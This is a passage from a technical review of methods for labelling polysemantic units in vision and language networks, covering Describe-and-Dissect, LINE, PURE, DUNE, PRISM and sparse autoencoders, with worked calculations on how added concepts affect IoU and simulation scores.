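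The human study in the same paper used only one-concept labels, so it did not measure the value of additional concepts. Linear explanations ranked first in that study, with an average correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect. These averages also depended partly on SigLIP's initial estimates of which images contained each concept. Without these estimates, linear explanations led the next-best method by 0.02 in ResNet-50 and 0.03 in ViT-B/16, not much more than the standard errors.

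The logical formulas score low partly because their vocabulary, Broden, lacks the animal species that ImageNet networks distinguish. Another problem is how Oikarinen and colleagues convert formulas into predictions. They multiply probabilities for AND and use $1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ for OR. For formulas with separate activation ranges, they multiply each formula's result by the midpoint of its range and add up the products. A picture that matches the formulas for three ranges therefore gets the sum of three midpoints, although adding activations is not part of the original method. This makes the score of 0.15 weak evidence that 15 concepts describe a unit worse than one concept does.

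### Related methods and later work

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) also uses weighted sums, but to describe how a unit affects the network's output instead of what activates it. The method finds the main direction in which the unit changes CLIP's image vector through later layers, then approximates that direction with a sparse sum of text vectors. Some units have large effects on images of several concepts. A unit's two sums could differ, since what activates it needn't resemble what it contributes to the output.

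Researchers have since applied simulation to other image models, sometimes without a separate simulator. Xu and colleagues used a similar process for vision-language models, with GPT-4o writing each explanation from a unit's top-activating samples. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies simulation to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. In its published examples, a Gemma model writes an explanation from captions of image patches and their activation scores, then also acts as the simulator. Oikarinen and Weng warned that using the same model for both tasks could overestimate the quality of explanations.

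*LINE* returns to a single label. It generates five pictures for each proposed concept and ranks the concepts by the average activation they produce, so it would probably choose something related to snow for a unit like 136. Its main comparison leaves out linear explanations, so it doesn't show whether its labels predict activations better than a weighted sum does. In the final step, a language model looks at the three highest-scoring concepts and proposes a broader one, which the method then tests with new pictures. Applied to "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled", this step might replace three terms of the sum with one and leave the term for dogs separate.

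## Several captions for one unit

Formulas and weighted sums can only use concepts from a predefined list. A unit that may detect small dark holes therefore received the terms "ocarina", "birdhouse", "rodent" and "harmonica". A captioning model can write its own phrase instead, as MILAN's does, and general-purpose models can now do this without a specially trained captioner. They can also write several phrases, which should suit polysemantic units. But most of these methods prompt the model for what a unit's images have in common, which can exclude a second concept from the start.

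### From images to five candidates

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which connects three existing models. Its probing dataset combines ImageNet's validation images with Broden.

1. In each top-activating image, find the threshold that best separates the active area from the rest, and cut out the largest active regions. Add these crops to the probing dataset.
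2. Take the images and crops with the highest average activation, and caption each one with BLIP, an image-captioning model from 2022.
3. Have GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, shorten the captions and then write five candidate labels that summarise what most of them share.
4. Generate 10 pictures of each candidate with Stable Diffusion, which produces images from text.
5. Run the 50 pictures through the network, rank them by the unit's activation, and return the candidate with the best score.

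If a unit's top-activating images all show dogs on grass, the captions "dogs" and "lawns" fit them equally well. Separate generated pictures of dogs and of lawns can show which of the two activates the unit.

The score of candidate $j$ is

$$\text{score}(j) = (5 - r_j)\,E_j$$

where $r_j$ is the candidate's place among the five, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. The places depend on the five highest-ranked pictures of each candidate, whose ranks Bai and colleagues square and average. $E_j$ is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the candidate's pictures and the real top-activating images.

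This score compares the candidates with each other, which causes trouble for a second concept. Suppose a unit responds to dog faces and, a little less strongly, to cupcakes, and the candidates are "dog faces", "cupcakes" and three poor guesses. The dog pictures take ranks 1 to 10 and the cupcakes 11 to 20, so their average squared ranks are 11 and 171. Cupcakes come second and get a multiplier of 3, close to the 4 for dogs.

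If three other phrases about dogs replace the poor guesses, the dog pictures take ranks 1 to 40 and the cupcakes come last. The cupcakes' score is then exactly 0, although the unit responds to them just as strongly as before.

### How the multi-label variant works

Describe-and-Dissect normally returns one label. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues describe a variant that keeps several of the highest-scoring candidates. If the CLIP similarity between the wordings of two labels exceeds 0.81, the variant drops the lower-scoring one. They don't specify how many of the top candidates it considers.

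There is also no minimum activation, so a candidate can become the second label by doing better than three bad ones, even if its pictures barely activate the unit. An easy way to exclude such labels would be to compare the unit's activation on each candidate's pictures with its activation on ordinary images.

### Where a minority concept disappears

The variant can only choose among the five candidates. For each one, GPT-3.5 is prompted for a single label of up to five words that covers "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities in the captions. If seven of ten captions mention snow and three mention dogs, "snowy scenes" follows this instruction. Prompting again would probably produce a similar label, such as "winter landscapes", rather than one that mentions dogs.

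One of the two worked examples in the prompt shows this omission. Four of its five captions describe plain or patterned backgrounds, and the fifth describes a white windmill with a red door. The example's answer is "multicolored textiles". Ignoring the windmill is sensible if it is a stray image or a bad caption, but GPT-3.5 cannot tell a stray image from the unit's second concept.

Xu and colleagues show a unit in a vision-language model that a single label could describe incompletely. The unit activates strongly on people in two rows of its example images and on a bracket in the last row. The label "people" fits most of the images but omits the bracket.

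The crops may make the problem worse. Cropping an image to its active region raises its average activation, so crops of the strongest images probably take up many of the places in the set that BLIP captions, leaving fewer for images of a weaker concept.

It is unclear how often the five candidates are rewordings of each other, but one of the paper's tests suggests that they are often close. Raters gave the first candidate an average of 3.84 out of 5 and gave the candidate chosen after the picture test 3.97. In the first block of ResNet-50, the two averages were equal, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the candidates there vary less.

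A label can include a second concept if a single candidate names both. Describe-and-Dissect labels one ResNet-50 unit "animal and human portraits" and another "oceanic and celestial scenes". Bai and colleagues mention this as a partial answer to polysemantic units. The method then doesn't have to choose between candidates that each name one concept, but both concepts must still be common enough in the captions for GPT-3.5 to include them.

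Skipping the summary also causes problems. When Bai and colleagues used the individual captions as candidates, a unit that responds to the colour orange received the label "pile of oranges", which fitted only one of the images. A summary removes details like this because they don't fit most of the images, and it removes minority concepts for the same reason.

### What a cutoff of 0.81 measures

Other comparisons in the paper suggest that a CLIP similarity of 0.81 is not a demanding standard for calling two labels duplicates, even though it is close to the score of 1 that identical texts get.

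| Texts compared | Average CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| Labels for the same unit, made with BLIP and with its successor BLIP-2 | 0.87 |
| Different people's descriptions of the same unit | 0.79 |
| The word "depictions" and people's descriptions of units | 0.79 |
| Labels for output units and the correct class names | 0.76 |

Two people's descriptions of the same unit would usually have a similarity below the cutoff, so the variant would keep both as separate labels. This is true even though the comparison covers only units for which at least two of the three descriptions had a similarity above 0.81. Some of the disagreement is real, because people often described different things in the same images. But the meaningless word "depictions" scores about as high as another person's description, so a similarity of 0.79 is little evidence of whether two labels have the same meaning.

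The filter probably works better on Describe-and-Dissect's own labels, which often use similar phrasing. The first row supports this, since changing the captioning model usually left the labels above the cutoff, so the filter should catch many simple rewordings.

The similarity score can't establish whether two labels refer to separate causes of activation. "Cradle" and "fire escape" are very different phrases, but Mu and Andreas attributed both to vertical rails. Conversely, labels for two unrelated things may share enough words to score above 0.81.

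### Units 508, 511 and 193

The variant's labels for unit 508 in the second block of ResNet-50 describe polka dots and metal textures, with the textures mostly in black and white. Its labels for unit 511 in the third block describe interior elements, also mostly in black and white.

"Black and white" makes both descriptions more exact, but it describes the things already named, as "NOT blue" does in the formula for the water unit. A list of captions doesn't show whether an entry is a second concept or a property of the first. "Dog faces, cupcakes" would mean that either one activates the unit, while "interiors, black and white" probably means that the unit prefers images with both properties. A logical formula would use OR for the first list and AND for the second.

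Unit 508 may still be polysemantic, because polka dots and metal textures seem to be different concepts. They could also be a single concept, since grilles and perforated sheets have regular rows of dark holes that look much like dots. Stable Diffusion could generate images to test this, showing smooth metal, coloured polka dots, and black-and-white scenes with neither metal nor dots. If smooth metal did not activate the unit, "metal textures" would not need to be a separate label.

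Unit 193 in the third block is closer to the kind of unit that would benefit most from several labels. Describe-and-Dissect labels it "patterned items", a typical umbrella term that could cover fabrics, tiles or snakes. Bai and colleagues list this among their failures and explain that the method falls back on a generic label when a unit is "uninterpretable or polysemantic". They don't determine which of the two applies here.

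The variant would help with unit 193 only if some of the five candidates were narrower than "patterned items". Bai and colleagues don't discuss its output for this unit. As evidence for the variant, they show a handful of units, which they describe as randomly selected, and comment on units 508 and 511. They report no ratings of the multiple labels or measurements of how well those labels predict activations.

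### The user study tested single labels

The paper's large user study supports the standard method. Crowd workers saw the 10 top-activating images of a unit and rated one label from each of four methods from 1 to 5. The study covered 800 units in ResNet-50 and 200 in a ResNet-18, with three workers per unit. For ResNet-50, the average ratings were 4.15 for Describe-and-Dissect, 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. Workers chose the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best 51 percent of the time.

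None of this applies to the multi-label variant. The workers rated whether a label accurately described most of the 10 images, nearly the same criterion GPT-3.5 was given, so a label that left out three images of dogs could still get the top rating. Bai and colleagues also selected the images with their own method, and they advise taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

*LINE* later reported a less favourable result for Describe-and-Dissect. The test used pictures generated from each label and measured how often they activated the unit more than ordinary images did. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly lower than CLIP-Dissect (0.85 compared with 0.87). *LINE* attributes this to the crops, which can be hard to interpret and lead to broad labels such as "various perched creatures". On the same network, however, Describe-and-Dissect's labels correlated better with the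 activations on real images.

### LINE's scoreboard

*LINE* tests a phrase and uses the result to propose another, whereas Describe-and-Dissect captions images first and then tests the captions. *LINE* first measures the unit's response to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and puts the five classes with the strongest responses on a scoreboard, along with five random ones. In each of 10 rounds, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given the scoreboard and proposes a new phrase of one to three words. The phrase's score is the unit's average activation on five generated pictures. After a final round that proposes a summary, *LINE* returns the phrase with the highest score.

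The language model supplied the winning label for an average of 25 percent of units, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name. The scoreboard also lists every phrase tested, with its pictures and the activation they produced, so a reader can inspect the runners-up.

The search looks for a single common feature. Its prompt requires each new phrase to relate to the highest-scoring ones and to generalise, unify or combine them. In one of the prompt's examples, a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a dalmatian lead to "polka dots". Generalising in this way is right for a unit like the one that detects vertical rails, but for a polysemantic unit it makes the model look for a connection that may not exist.

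For example, the initial scoreboard for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365 had "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model first proposed "parallel bars", which was already on the scoreboard at 0.35, and then "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third round it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. Most of the remaining proposals were variations on weights and bars, including "dumbbell" and "barbell", which were already on the scoreboard. The model never proposed anything like "billiard hall".

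The developers acknowledge that the search focused too narrowly on weightlifting and may have missed other things the unit responds to. The summary, "table-based exercise", was meant to cover both activities but scored 0.66, lower than either "weightlifting" or "pool table" alone. This suggests that the two should be listed separately instead of under one name, but the evidence isn't strong because an image generator may not be able to depict table-based exercise. The network classifies scenes, so the unit could also be responding to recreation rooms, which the search didn't test.

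### Three labels instead of one

An appendix to *LINE* tests a simple multi-label version, LINE-3, which joins the three highest-scoring phrases with "AND". For unit 1255, these would be "weightlifting", "pool table" and "dumbbell". *LINE* compares this version with INVERT's logical formulas of length one and three. In the table, AUC is the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than an ordinary image does. The correlation comes from simulation with SigLIP on real images.

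| Network | Measure | LINE | LINE-3 | INVERT | INVERT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AUC | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Correlation | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.087 |
| DINOv3 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DINOv3 | Correlation | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| All six networks | AUC | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| All six networks | Correlation | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.051 |

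Three labels score higher than one on average for both methods, and LINE-3 scores higher than INVERT-3. The developers call LINE-3's scores consistently better, but its AUC on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, is lower than the single label's. The correlations are far below those Oikarinen and Weng obtained, so only the comparisons within the table are informative.

The small rise in AUC doesn't show that each added label is correct. Given the caption "Weightlifting AND pool table AND dumbbell", the image generator tries to put all three in one picture. If weightlifting activates the unit, the picture can score well even if the pool table contributes nothing. "AND" is also a poor description of a unit that responds to any one of the concepts alone. The correlation is somewhat better evidence because it uses real images, and it rose on all six networks. But an added synonym could raise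 it by helping SigLIP recognise the first concept more reliably.

The developers kept the single label as their main method partly because, they write, the combined descriptions can be "overly complicated or consist of synonyms". In the published scoreboards, the two best phrases for one unit are "barber's chair" and "barber chair", and for another they are "airliner" and "airplane". A wording filter like the one in Describe-and-Dissect would remove some of these pairs.

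For other units, the second-highest caption also scores high. Unit 1277 of the ImageNet ResNet-50 has "geyser" at 3.77 and "oxygen mask" at 2.90. The unit's activation exceeds 2.23 on only 1 percent of real images, so both scores are high, and the single label "geyser" leaves out a strong response to "oxygen mask". The two responses may not be separate, since generated pictures of oxygen masks may contain white mist, as pictures of geysers do. Pictures of masks without mist would be a good test.

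For one ResNet-18 unit, the label "washer" scores 6.79 and "gong" scores 6.77, but the summary, "metal object", scores only 1.21. A gong and the door of a washing machine are both large discs, so "disc" might replace both labels. A filter based on wording would probably keep both, because comparing the words would not show that the objects share a shape.

### Contrasting images and agents

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs each top-activating image with a similar image that activates the unit only weakly. A vision-language model then describes the concepts that are present in the first set and absent from the second. If coloured polka dots activated unit 508 weakly, the contrast would show that "black and white" matters. The method aims for a more specific label, though, and still starts with the top-activating images.

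An agent can choose which images to compare. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for finding a unit's top-activating images and for creating and editing images. MAIA can form a hypothesis about a unit, test it and revise it, as a person would to check whether the unit responds to dogs without snow.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use this kind of agent in *AnyBottle* to name features from a sparse autoencoder. They point out that a single comparison with CLIP tends to miss the boundaries of a concept. An agent can test those boundaries by generating or editing images, for example to find out whether a feature responds to colour or shape. It can still overlook a second concept if it stops after finding a convincing first one.

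Such experiments are computationally demanding. Stammer and colleagues consider them too demanding to run on a full set of features and apply them only to the few dozen that a task needs. They also recommend that a person check the names. Describe-and-Dissect takes about 39 seconds per unit on an older graphics processor, or roughly 22 hours for the 2,048 units in the last block of ResNet-50.

For language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) separates a unit's concepts before refining their explanations. One agent writes broad explanations that try to cover all the strongly activating texts, another breaks those explanations into their smallest parts, and a third groups the parts by meaning. The method then refines a separate explanation for each group, using the unit's activations as feedback. A minority concept is more likely to be captured this way because the first agent only has to mention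 it, not find something it shares with the other concepts.

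## Grouping a unit's images before naming them

Describe-and-Dissect can lose a minority concept because it writes labels that fit most of a unit's images. Dividing the images into groups before naming each group avoids this. Once a unit's dog pictures are separated from its snow pictures, a label that fits most of the dog group has to mention dogs. Even a tool that returns a single word could then give the unit two accurate labels, one for each group.

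Grouping images by appearance can separate images that activate a unit for the same reason. Mu and Andreas found a unit that responds to the vertical rails in both cradles and fire escapes, but grouping by appearance would put them in different groups. Some newer methods instead group images by which units in the layer below produced the activation.

### PURE: grouping by cause

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a unit is polysemantic when several circuits pass through it. A *circuit* is a set of connected units that together do one job. If a unit responds to dogs and to mazes, one set of lower-layer units should activate it on dogs and a different set on mazes. The paper's method looks for these sets.

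1. Collect the 100 images that activate unit $k$ most.
2. For each image, calculate how much each unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to the activation:

$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

3. Each image now has a list of contributions, one for every lower-layer unit. Divide the 100 lists into groups with k-means, the algorithm that La Rosa and colleagues used to divide activations by strength.
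4. Treat each group as a separate "virtual" unit. To place a new image, calculate its list of contributions and find the group with the nearest centre.

$A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations of units $i$ and $k$, and the derivative measures how much $A_k$ would change if $A_i$ changed slightly. A lower-layer unit therefore gets a high score only if it is active on the image and unit $k$ is sensitive to it.

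Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. Unit 2 split into shaggy dogs and mazes, unit 1381 of ResNet-50 into printed letters and orcas, and unit 915 into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. PURE has no naming step, so the researchers chose these names themselves. The network doesn't change, because the virtual units exist only in the analysis.

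### A survey of 2,048 units

To estimate how many units need splitting, Dreyer and colleagues examined all 2,048 units in this layer of ResNet-50. They cropped each unit's 100 images to the part that activates the unit, converted the crops to CLIP vectors and divided the vectors into two groups with k-means. They subtracted the average distance within the groups from the average distance between them. A large difference suggests that the unit responds to two visually distinct concepts.

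Splitting made the groups more uniform for most units, and much more uniform for "a few hundred". This survey groups the CLIP vectors directly, without using the contributions from the layer below. It therefore measures how many units have visually distinct images, regardless of what caused the activations.

K-means divides a unit's images even when the unit has a single concept, so some gap between the groups is unavoidable. For example, if a set of numbers follows one bell curve and k-means divides it down the middle, two numbers from different halves are on average 2.4 times as far apart as two from the same half. The effect is much weaker for vectors with hundreds of entries, such as CLIP's, but it doesn't disappear. Only an unusually large gap therefore suggests more than one concept. Dreyer and colleagues don't give a cut-off, so "a few hundred" is a rough count.

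The survey can also miss units with more than two concepts. Unit 1177 has very varied images, but dividing them into two groups hardly helps, apparently because the unit responds to three things. Suppose that two images of the same concept are 0.5 apart and two images of different concepts are 1 apart. A unit with two equally common concepts has a gap of 0.5. With three equally common concepts, one group has to hold two of them, which raises the average distance within groups to 0.7 and lowers the gap to 0.3, so the unit looks less polysemantic by this measure.

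Dreyer and colleagues also illustrate PURE on five randomly chosen units, describing two as monosemantic and three as polysemantic. One of the polysemantic units again seems to need three groups. Five units are too few to estimate how common units like 1177 are, but the sample suggests they aren't very rare.

### Why causes are better evidence than appearance

If different lower-layer units activate a unit on two sets of images, the network distinguishes those sets in some way. A difference in appearance doesn't show that the network distinguishes them. Unit 271 of ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and dogs, whose CLIP embeddings are far apart. Dreyer and colleagues think that the unit detects triangles, which occur in the windmills' sails and the dogs' ears. A tool that grouped images by appearance would give this unit two labels, neither of which would mention triangles.

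Grouping by cause also ignores parts of an image that don't affect the unit. An earlier method, by O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), compares the activations of the unit's whole layer, which reflect everything in the image. One unit in the PURE experiments responds to vegetation on the horizon. If some of its images contain boats and others airplanes, the layer's activations differ greatly between them, but the contributions to this one unit are much more alike.

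In all three ResNets, PURE's groups were more distinct in CLIP's representation than groups based on the whole layer. They were nearly as distinct as groups made directly from the cropped images with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. But this test gives higher scores to groups that look different from each other, so PURE would score lower for correctly keeping the dogs and windmills together. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing with human feedback or in controlled settings.

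*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) found a similar advantage in GPT-2 small, a language model. Foote multiplied each input to a unit by the unit's weight for that input, which removes information the unit doesn't use, and then grouped text examples by the results. Compared with grouping by the unweighted inputs, this reduced the typical distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the typical distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73.

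Grouping by cause can still go wrong when many of the top images belong to one ImageNet class. Their contributions may be almost identical, in which case they form one group and all the other images form the second. This happened with a unit whose images included many lacewings, a kind of insect, and with another whose images included many buckeyes. The split in such cases may reflect the make-up of ImageNet more than the unit's functions.

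PURE also looks back only one layer, where the units may be polysemantic too. If a lower-layer unit responds to both dogs and mazes, the two concepts share a cause and are harder to separate. PURE could make the opposite error too, splitting one concept in two. For example, a network could detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads with different units and combine them in the next layer. The combining unit would then have two sets of causes but only one concept, "dog head".

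PURE is good evidence that a unit combines several detectors, but it doesn't show that the network uses their outputs differently. As in the layer that La Rosa and colleagues studied, a unit's activation pushes any given class score in the same direction, whatever caused the activation.

### DUNE: turning the groups into units

*DUNE* replaces a polysemantic unit with several *subunits*, one for each group of images, without changing the network's output. Its main experiment covers the 768 units in the last layer of a DINOv2 model. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which represents each patch of an image as a *token*, a list of numbers that later layers update.

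1. Collect the tokens on which the unit is most active.
2. For each token, multiply the activation of every lower-layer unit by its connection weight to the unit. The products are the exact contributions to the unit's activation. Scale each list to the same length, so that the grouping depends on which units contributed and not on how strongly.
3. Group the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. It leaves out tokens that don't clearly belong to any group.
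4. Give each group a subunit and divide the original weights among the subunits. A lower-layer unit that contributes mainly to one group connects only to that subunit. If there is no clear winner, the subunits share its weight equally.
5. Add the subunits' activations to recover the original one.

The second step is the same calculation as Foote's. It also matches PURE's when the unit is a weighted sum of its inputs, because the derivative with respect to each input is then that input's weight.

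The main experiment sampled two tokens from each ImageNet training image and collected 400,000 of them for each unit. These make up about 16 percent of the sample and cover a far wider range of activations than the top 100 images do.

To illustrate the last two steps with numbers, suppose a unit responds to dogs and violins and has three inputs, which detect fur, strings and edges.

| Input | Original weight | Dog subunit | Violin subunit |
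|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Strings | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Edges | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For a patch with activations of 5 for fur, 0 for strings and 2 for edges, the original unit outputs $0.8 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 4.8$. The dog subunit outputs 4.4 and the violin subunit 0.4, which add up to 4.8.

### What the subunits improve

A classifier built on DINOv2 keeps its accuracy of 84.3 percent with the subunits in place, so researchers can study them without damaging the network. This isn't evidence that the groups are meaningful, because any division of the weights that adds up to the originals, even a random one, gives the same output.

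The evidence for the groups has to come from other measures. The *coherence score* compares the 100 images that most activate a subunit and is 100 if the network represents them identically. The table's other measure is simulation in the style of Oikarinen and Weng, with one concept per subunit.

| DINOv2 units | Coherence | Correlation with one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 0.10 |
| Split at random | 35.7 | 0.13 |
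| Split by cause, k-means | 52.7 | 0.36 |
| Split by cause, HDBSCAN (*DUNE*) | 64.9 | 0.34 |

The random split is the most important comparison because it has about as many subunits but gains almost nothing, so the improvement must come from grouping the causes. The correlation is more convincing than the coherence score, which uses the network's own representation. That representation depends on the same lower-layer activations that the method groups, so some increase in coherence is expected.

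However, the correlation compares each label only with its own subunit. Testing whether the labels together describe the original unit better would require adding up the subunits' predicted activations and comparing the total with the unit's real activation.

*DUNE* also reports a test in which three vision-language models compared sets of top-activating images and chose the more coherent set. The subunits won 67 percent of their comparisons, compared with 43 percent for the original units. An older technique, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, won 78 percent but reduced the classifier's accuracy to 78.3 percent.

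The gains vary between networks. In ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, the average correlation rose only from 0.182 to 0.185. Most labelling tools in this field began with convolutional networks, so the result for DINOv2 may not apply to the units people have studied most.

A further experiment used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can describe images, to test whether the subunits have separate effects. For a picture of a cake, for example, the developers identified the subunits that made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether there was a cake. They set these subunits to zero and had the model write a new caption. Across 2,955 pairs of images and objects, 69 percent of the new captions no longer mentioned the object, and they kept 56 percent of the other objects in the original captions. With the best setting for whole units, the figures were 55 and 41 percent.

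This is stronger evidence than the groups alone, because changing a subunit affects the target object more selectively than changing a whole unit does. The comparison doesn't include randomly split units, though, so part of the advantage could come from making smaller changes.

### Choosing the number of groups

PURE sorts each unit's images into two groups by default, so it splits even units with one concept. Dreyer and colleagues also tried three, four and five groups. The groups generally became more uniform as the number increased, but they also became less distinct from one another. The researchers conclude that most units are fairly monosemantic. A unit with exactly two concepts could show the same pattern, however, because k-means would have to divide at least one of the concepts to make five groups.

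Foote lets the number of groups vary. His method puts each text example in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the remaining ones are more than 0.5 apart. On this scale, 0 means two lists of contributions point in the same direction and 1 means they are perpendicular. A unit with one concept can end up with a single group.

This approach can also keep a very small group separate. In one unit that Foote examined, examples of the common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. K-means with two groups might well split the common behaviour in half and leave the rare examples in one of the halves. Foote also kept the first 100 examples above 75 percent of the unit's maximum activation instead of the 100 strongest, which gives weaker responses a better chance of inclusion.

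*DUNE* uses HDBSCAN to determine the number of groups. Unit 37 has a single group, so the method leaves it whole, but it splits unit 28 into two subunits and unit 286 into four. The algorithm still needs a minimum group size, and the result depends heavily on this setting and on the number of tokens.

| Tokens per unit | Minimum group size | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
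| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 11.4 |

The developers adjusted these settings to give the layer roughly as many subunits as the competing methods had features. The average of eight therefore doesn't estimate how many concepts a DINOv2 unit has. Even with the fewest tokens, the method split 673 of the 768 units, so whether it leaves a unit whole also depends on the settings.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also groups before naming, but for language models. It collects 1,000 text excerpts that strongly activate a unit, divides them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. It always makes five groups, but similar labels indicate that groups belong together. For one unit, nearly all the labels mentioned units of time. Checking for similar labels is a sensible way to detect unnecessary splits, but it has the same weakness as the similarity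 cut-off in Describe-and-Dissect, which also compares only wording.

The extra labels are also hard to score fairly. The PRISM study generated texts from each label and measured how often they activated the unit more than ordinary texts did. In GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier single-label method. But the five labels averaged only 0.65, and choosing the best of five raises the score even when the labels are poor. The best of five labels written for randomly mixed sentences scored 0.68.

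### Sparse autoencoders as replacement units

Sparse autoencoders go further and replace all of a layer's units with new features, but evidence suggests they reduce the mixing of concepts without eliminating it. *DUNE* tested seven kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2. In five of them, the average correlation with a single concept was between 0.27 and 0.33, well above the 0.10 for the original units but still too low for one concept to describe a feature completely. Six of the seven lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.4 to 6.7 percentage points because they reproduce the layer only approximately. The seventh preserved accuracy, but its features were less coherent than the original units. The features also changed between training runs on the same data, with an average similarity of 13 to 87 percent depending on the type. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing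 method, although it also reports that sparse autoencoders had higher correlations than its own method in ConvNeXtV2 and in a larger DINOv2. In language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* found that the five labels for a feature were most alike in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. This is weak evidence that each feature responds to one concept, because even the best of those labels scored only 0.54 on average, where 0.5 is chance.

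## Whether added concepts describe the unit or fit chance

Extra labels can raise a unit's score even when they are wrong. In the PRISM study, the best of five labels written for randomly mixed sentences still scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Logical formulas have a similar problem. Mu and Andreas report that average IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, but they computed it on the same images used to choose the formulas. Part of the rise could therefore be coincidence, and IoU is simple enough that we can estimate how much.

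### When an OR term raises IoU

Suppose that a formula's mask shares $I$ positions with the unit's active region, and that the two together cover $U$ positions. Joining another concept with OR brings in $a$ active positions that the formula had missed and $b$ inactive ones. The active positions already count towards $U$, so only the inactive ones enlarge it. The new IoU is $(I+a)/(U+b)$, and

$$\frac{I+a}{U+b} > \frac{I}{U} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}$$

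In other words, the IoU rises if the ratio of correct to wrong positions in the new term exceeds the current IoU.

The earlier example of a unit that responds to snow and dogs follows this rule. "Snow" scored 0.20, and "dog" added 500 active positions and 1,500 inactive ones. That ratio of 0.33 is above 0.20, so "snow OR dog" scored higher. When 700 of the active positions were on snow and 300 were on dogs, "snow" scored 0.30. The ratio for "dog" was then 300 to 1,700, or 0.18, which is below 0.30, so adding "dog" lowered the score.

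At an IoU of 0.059, a new term needs to add only about 6 correct positions for every 100 wrong ones to improve the score, so the unit can be inactive on 94 percent of the region the term adds. This is a weak requirement for a description, but it is well above chance. The unit's mask covers 0.5 percent of all positions, so a random region contains about 0.5 active positions for every 100 inactive ones, roughly a twelfth of what the new term needs.

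How accurate a new term must be also depends on how well the formula already fits. At an IoU of 0.03, the term needs only 3 correct positions per 100 wrong ones, while at 0.17 it needs 17 per 100. Further concepts are therefore easiest to add for units that the first concept describes badly. A long list of concepts may mean that the unit responds to many things, or that nothing on the list fits it well.

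For exclusions, the rule is reversed. If AND NOT removes $a$ active positions and $b$ inactive ones from the formula's mask, the IoU rises when $a/b$ is below the current IoU. The formula for unit 106, the sports-field unit, scores 0.17 and excludes football fields and railings. At that score, an exclusion can remove up to about 17 active positions for every 100 inactive ones without lowering the IoU. At that limit, the unit would be active on almost 15 percent of the excluded region, nearly 30 times its average rate. A unit whose formula includes "NOT football field" may therefore still respond strongly to football fields, though less than to the other fields in the formula.

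### Thousands of chances to pass

Every candidate has to meet the same threshold, so a search that tries thousands of them is more likely to find one that passes by luck. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, an ordinary beam search using Broden's concepts scored about 53,800 formulas per unit to find one with three concepts. It extended each of 15 partial formulas with almost 1,200 concepts, in three ways.

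Luck matters most for rare concepts. A convolutional unit outputs one value for each cell of a coarse grid, so the number of separate chances depends on the number of cells and not on the number of pixels. Consider a concept that covers 17 cells in the whole dataset and has nothing to do with the unit. If just one of those cells is active, the ratio is 1 to 16, or 0.0625, which passes the bar of 0.059. Treating the cells as independent, the probability that at least one is active is

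$$1 - 0.995^{17} \approx 0.08$$

With 100 such concepts on the list, about eight would raise the IoU by chance. A concept that covers 1,000 cells would raise it only if 56 of them were active, and about 5 would be active by chance, so even thousands of attempts would hardly ever produce a match that way.

However, lucky rare concepts can't raise the IoU by much. For example, a dataset of 20,000 images with a 7 × 7 grid each has 980,000 cells, of which 4,900 are active. $U$ is then at least 4,900, so raising the IoU by 0.04, the average increase in Mu and Andreas's experiment, requires at least 196 more correct cells. Nine OR terms would have to add about 22 correct cells each, even if they added no wrong ones. A lucky concept of the kind above adds one or two. Neighbouring cells tend to be active together, which makes coincidences larger, but probably not large enough. Chance may well explain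 some of the last terms in a ten-concept formula, but it is unlikely to explain most of the average increase.

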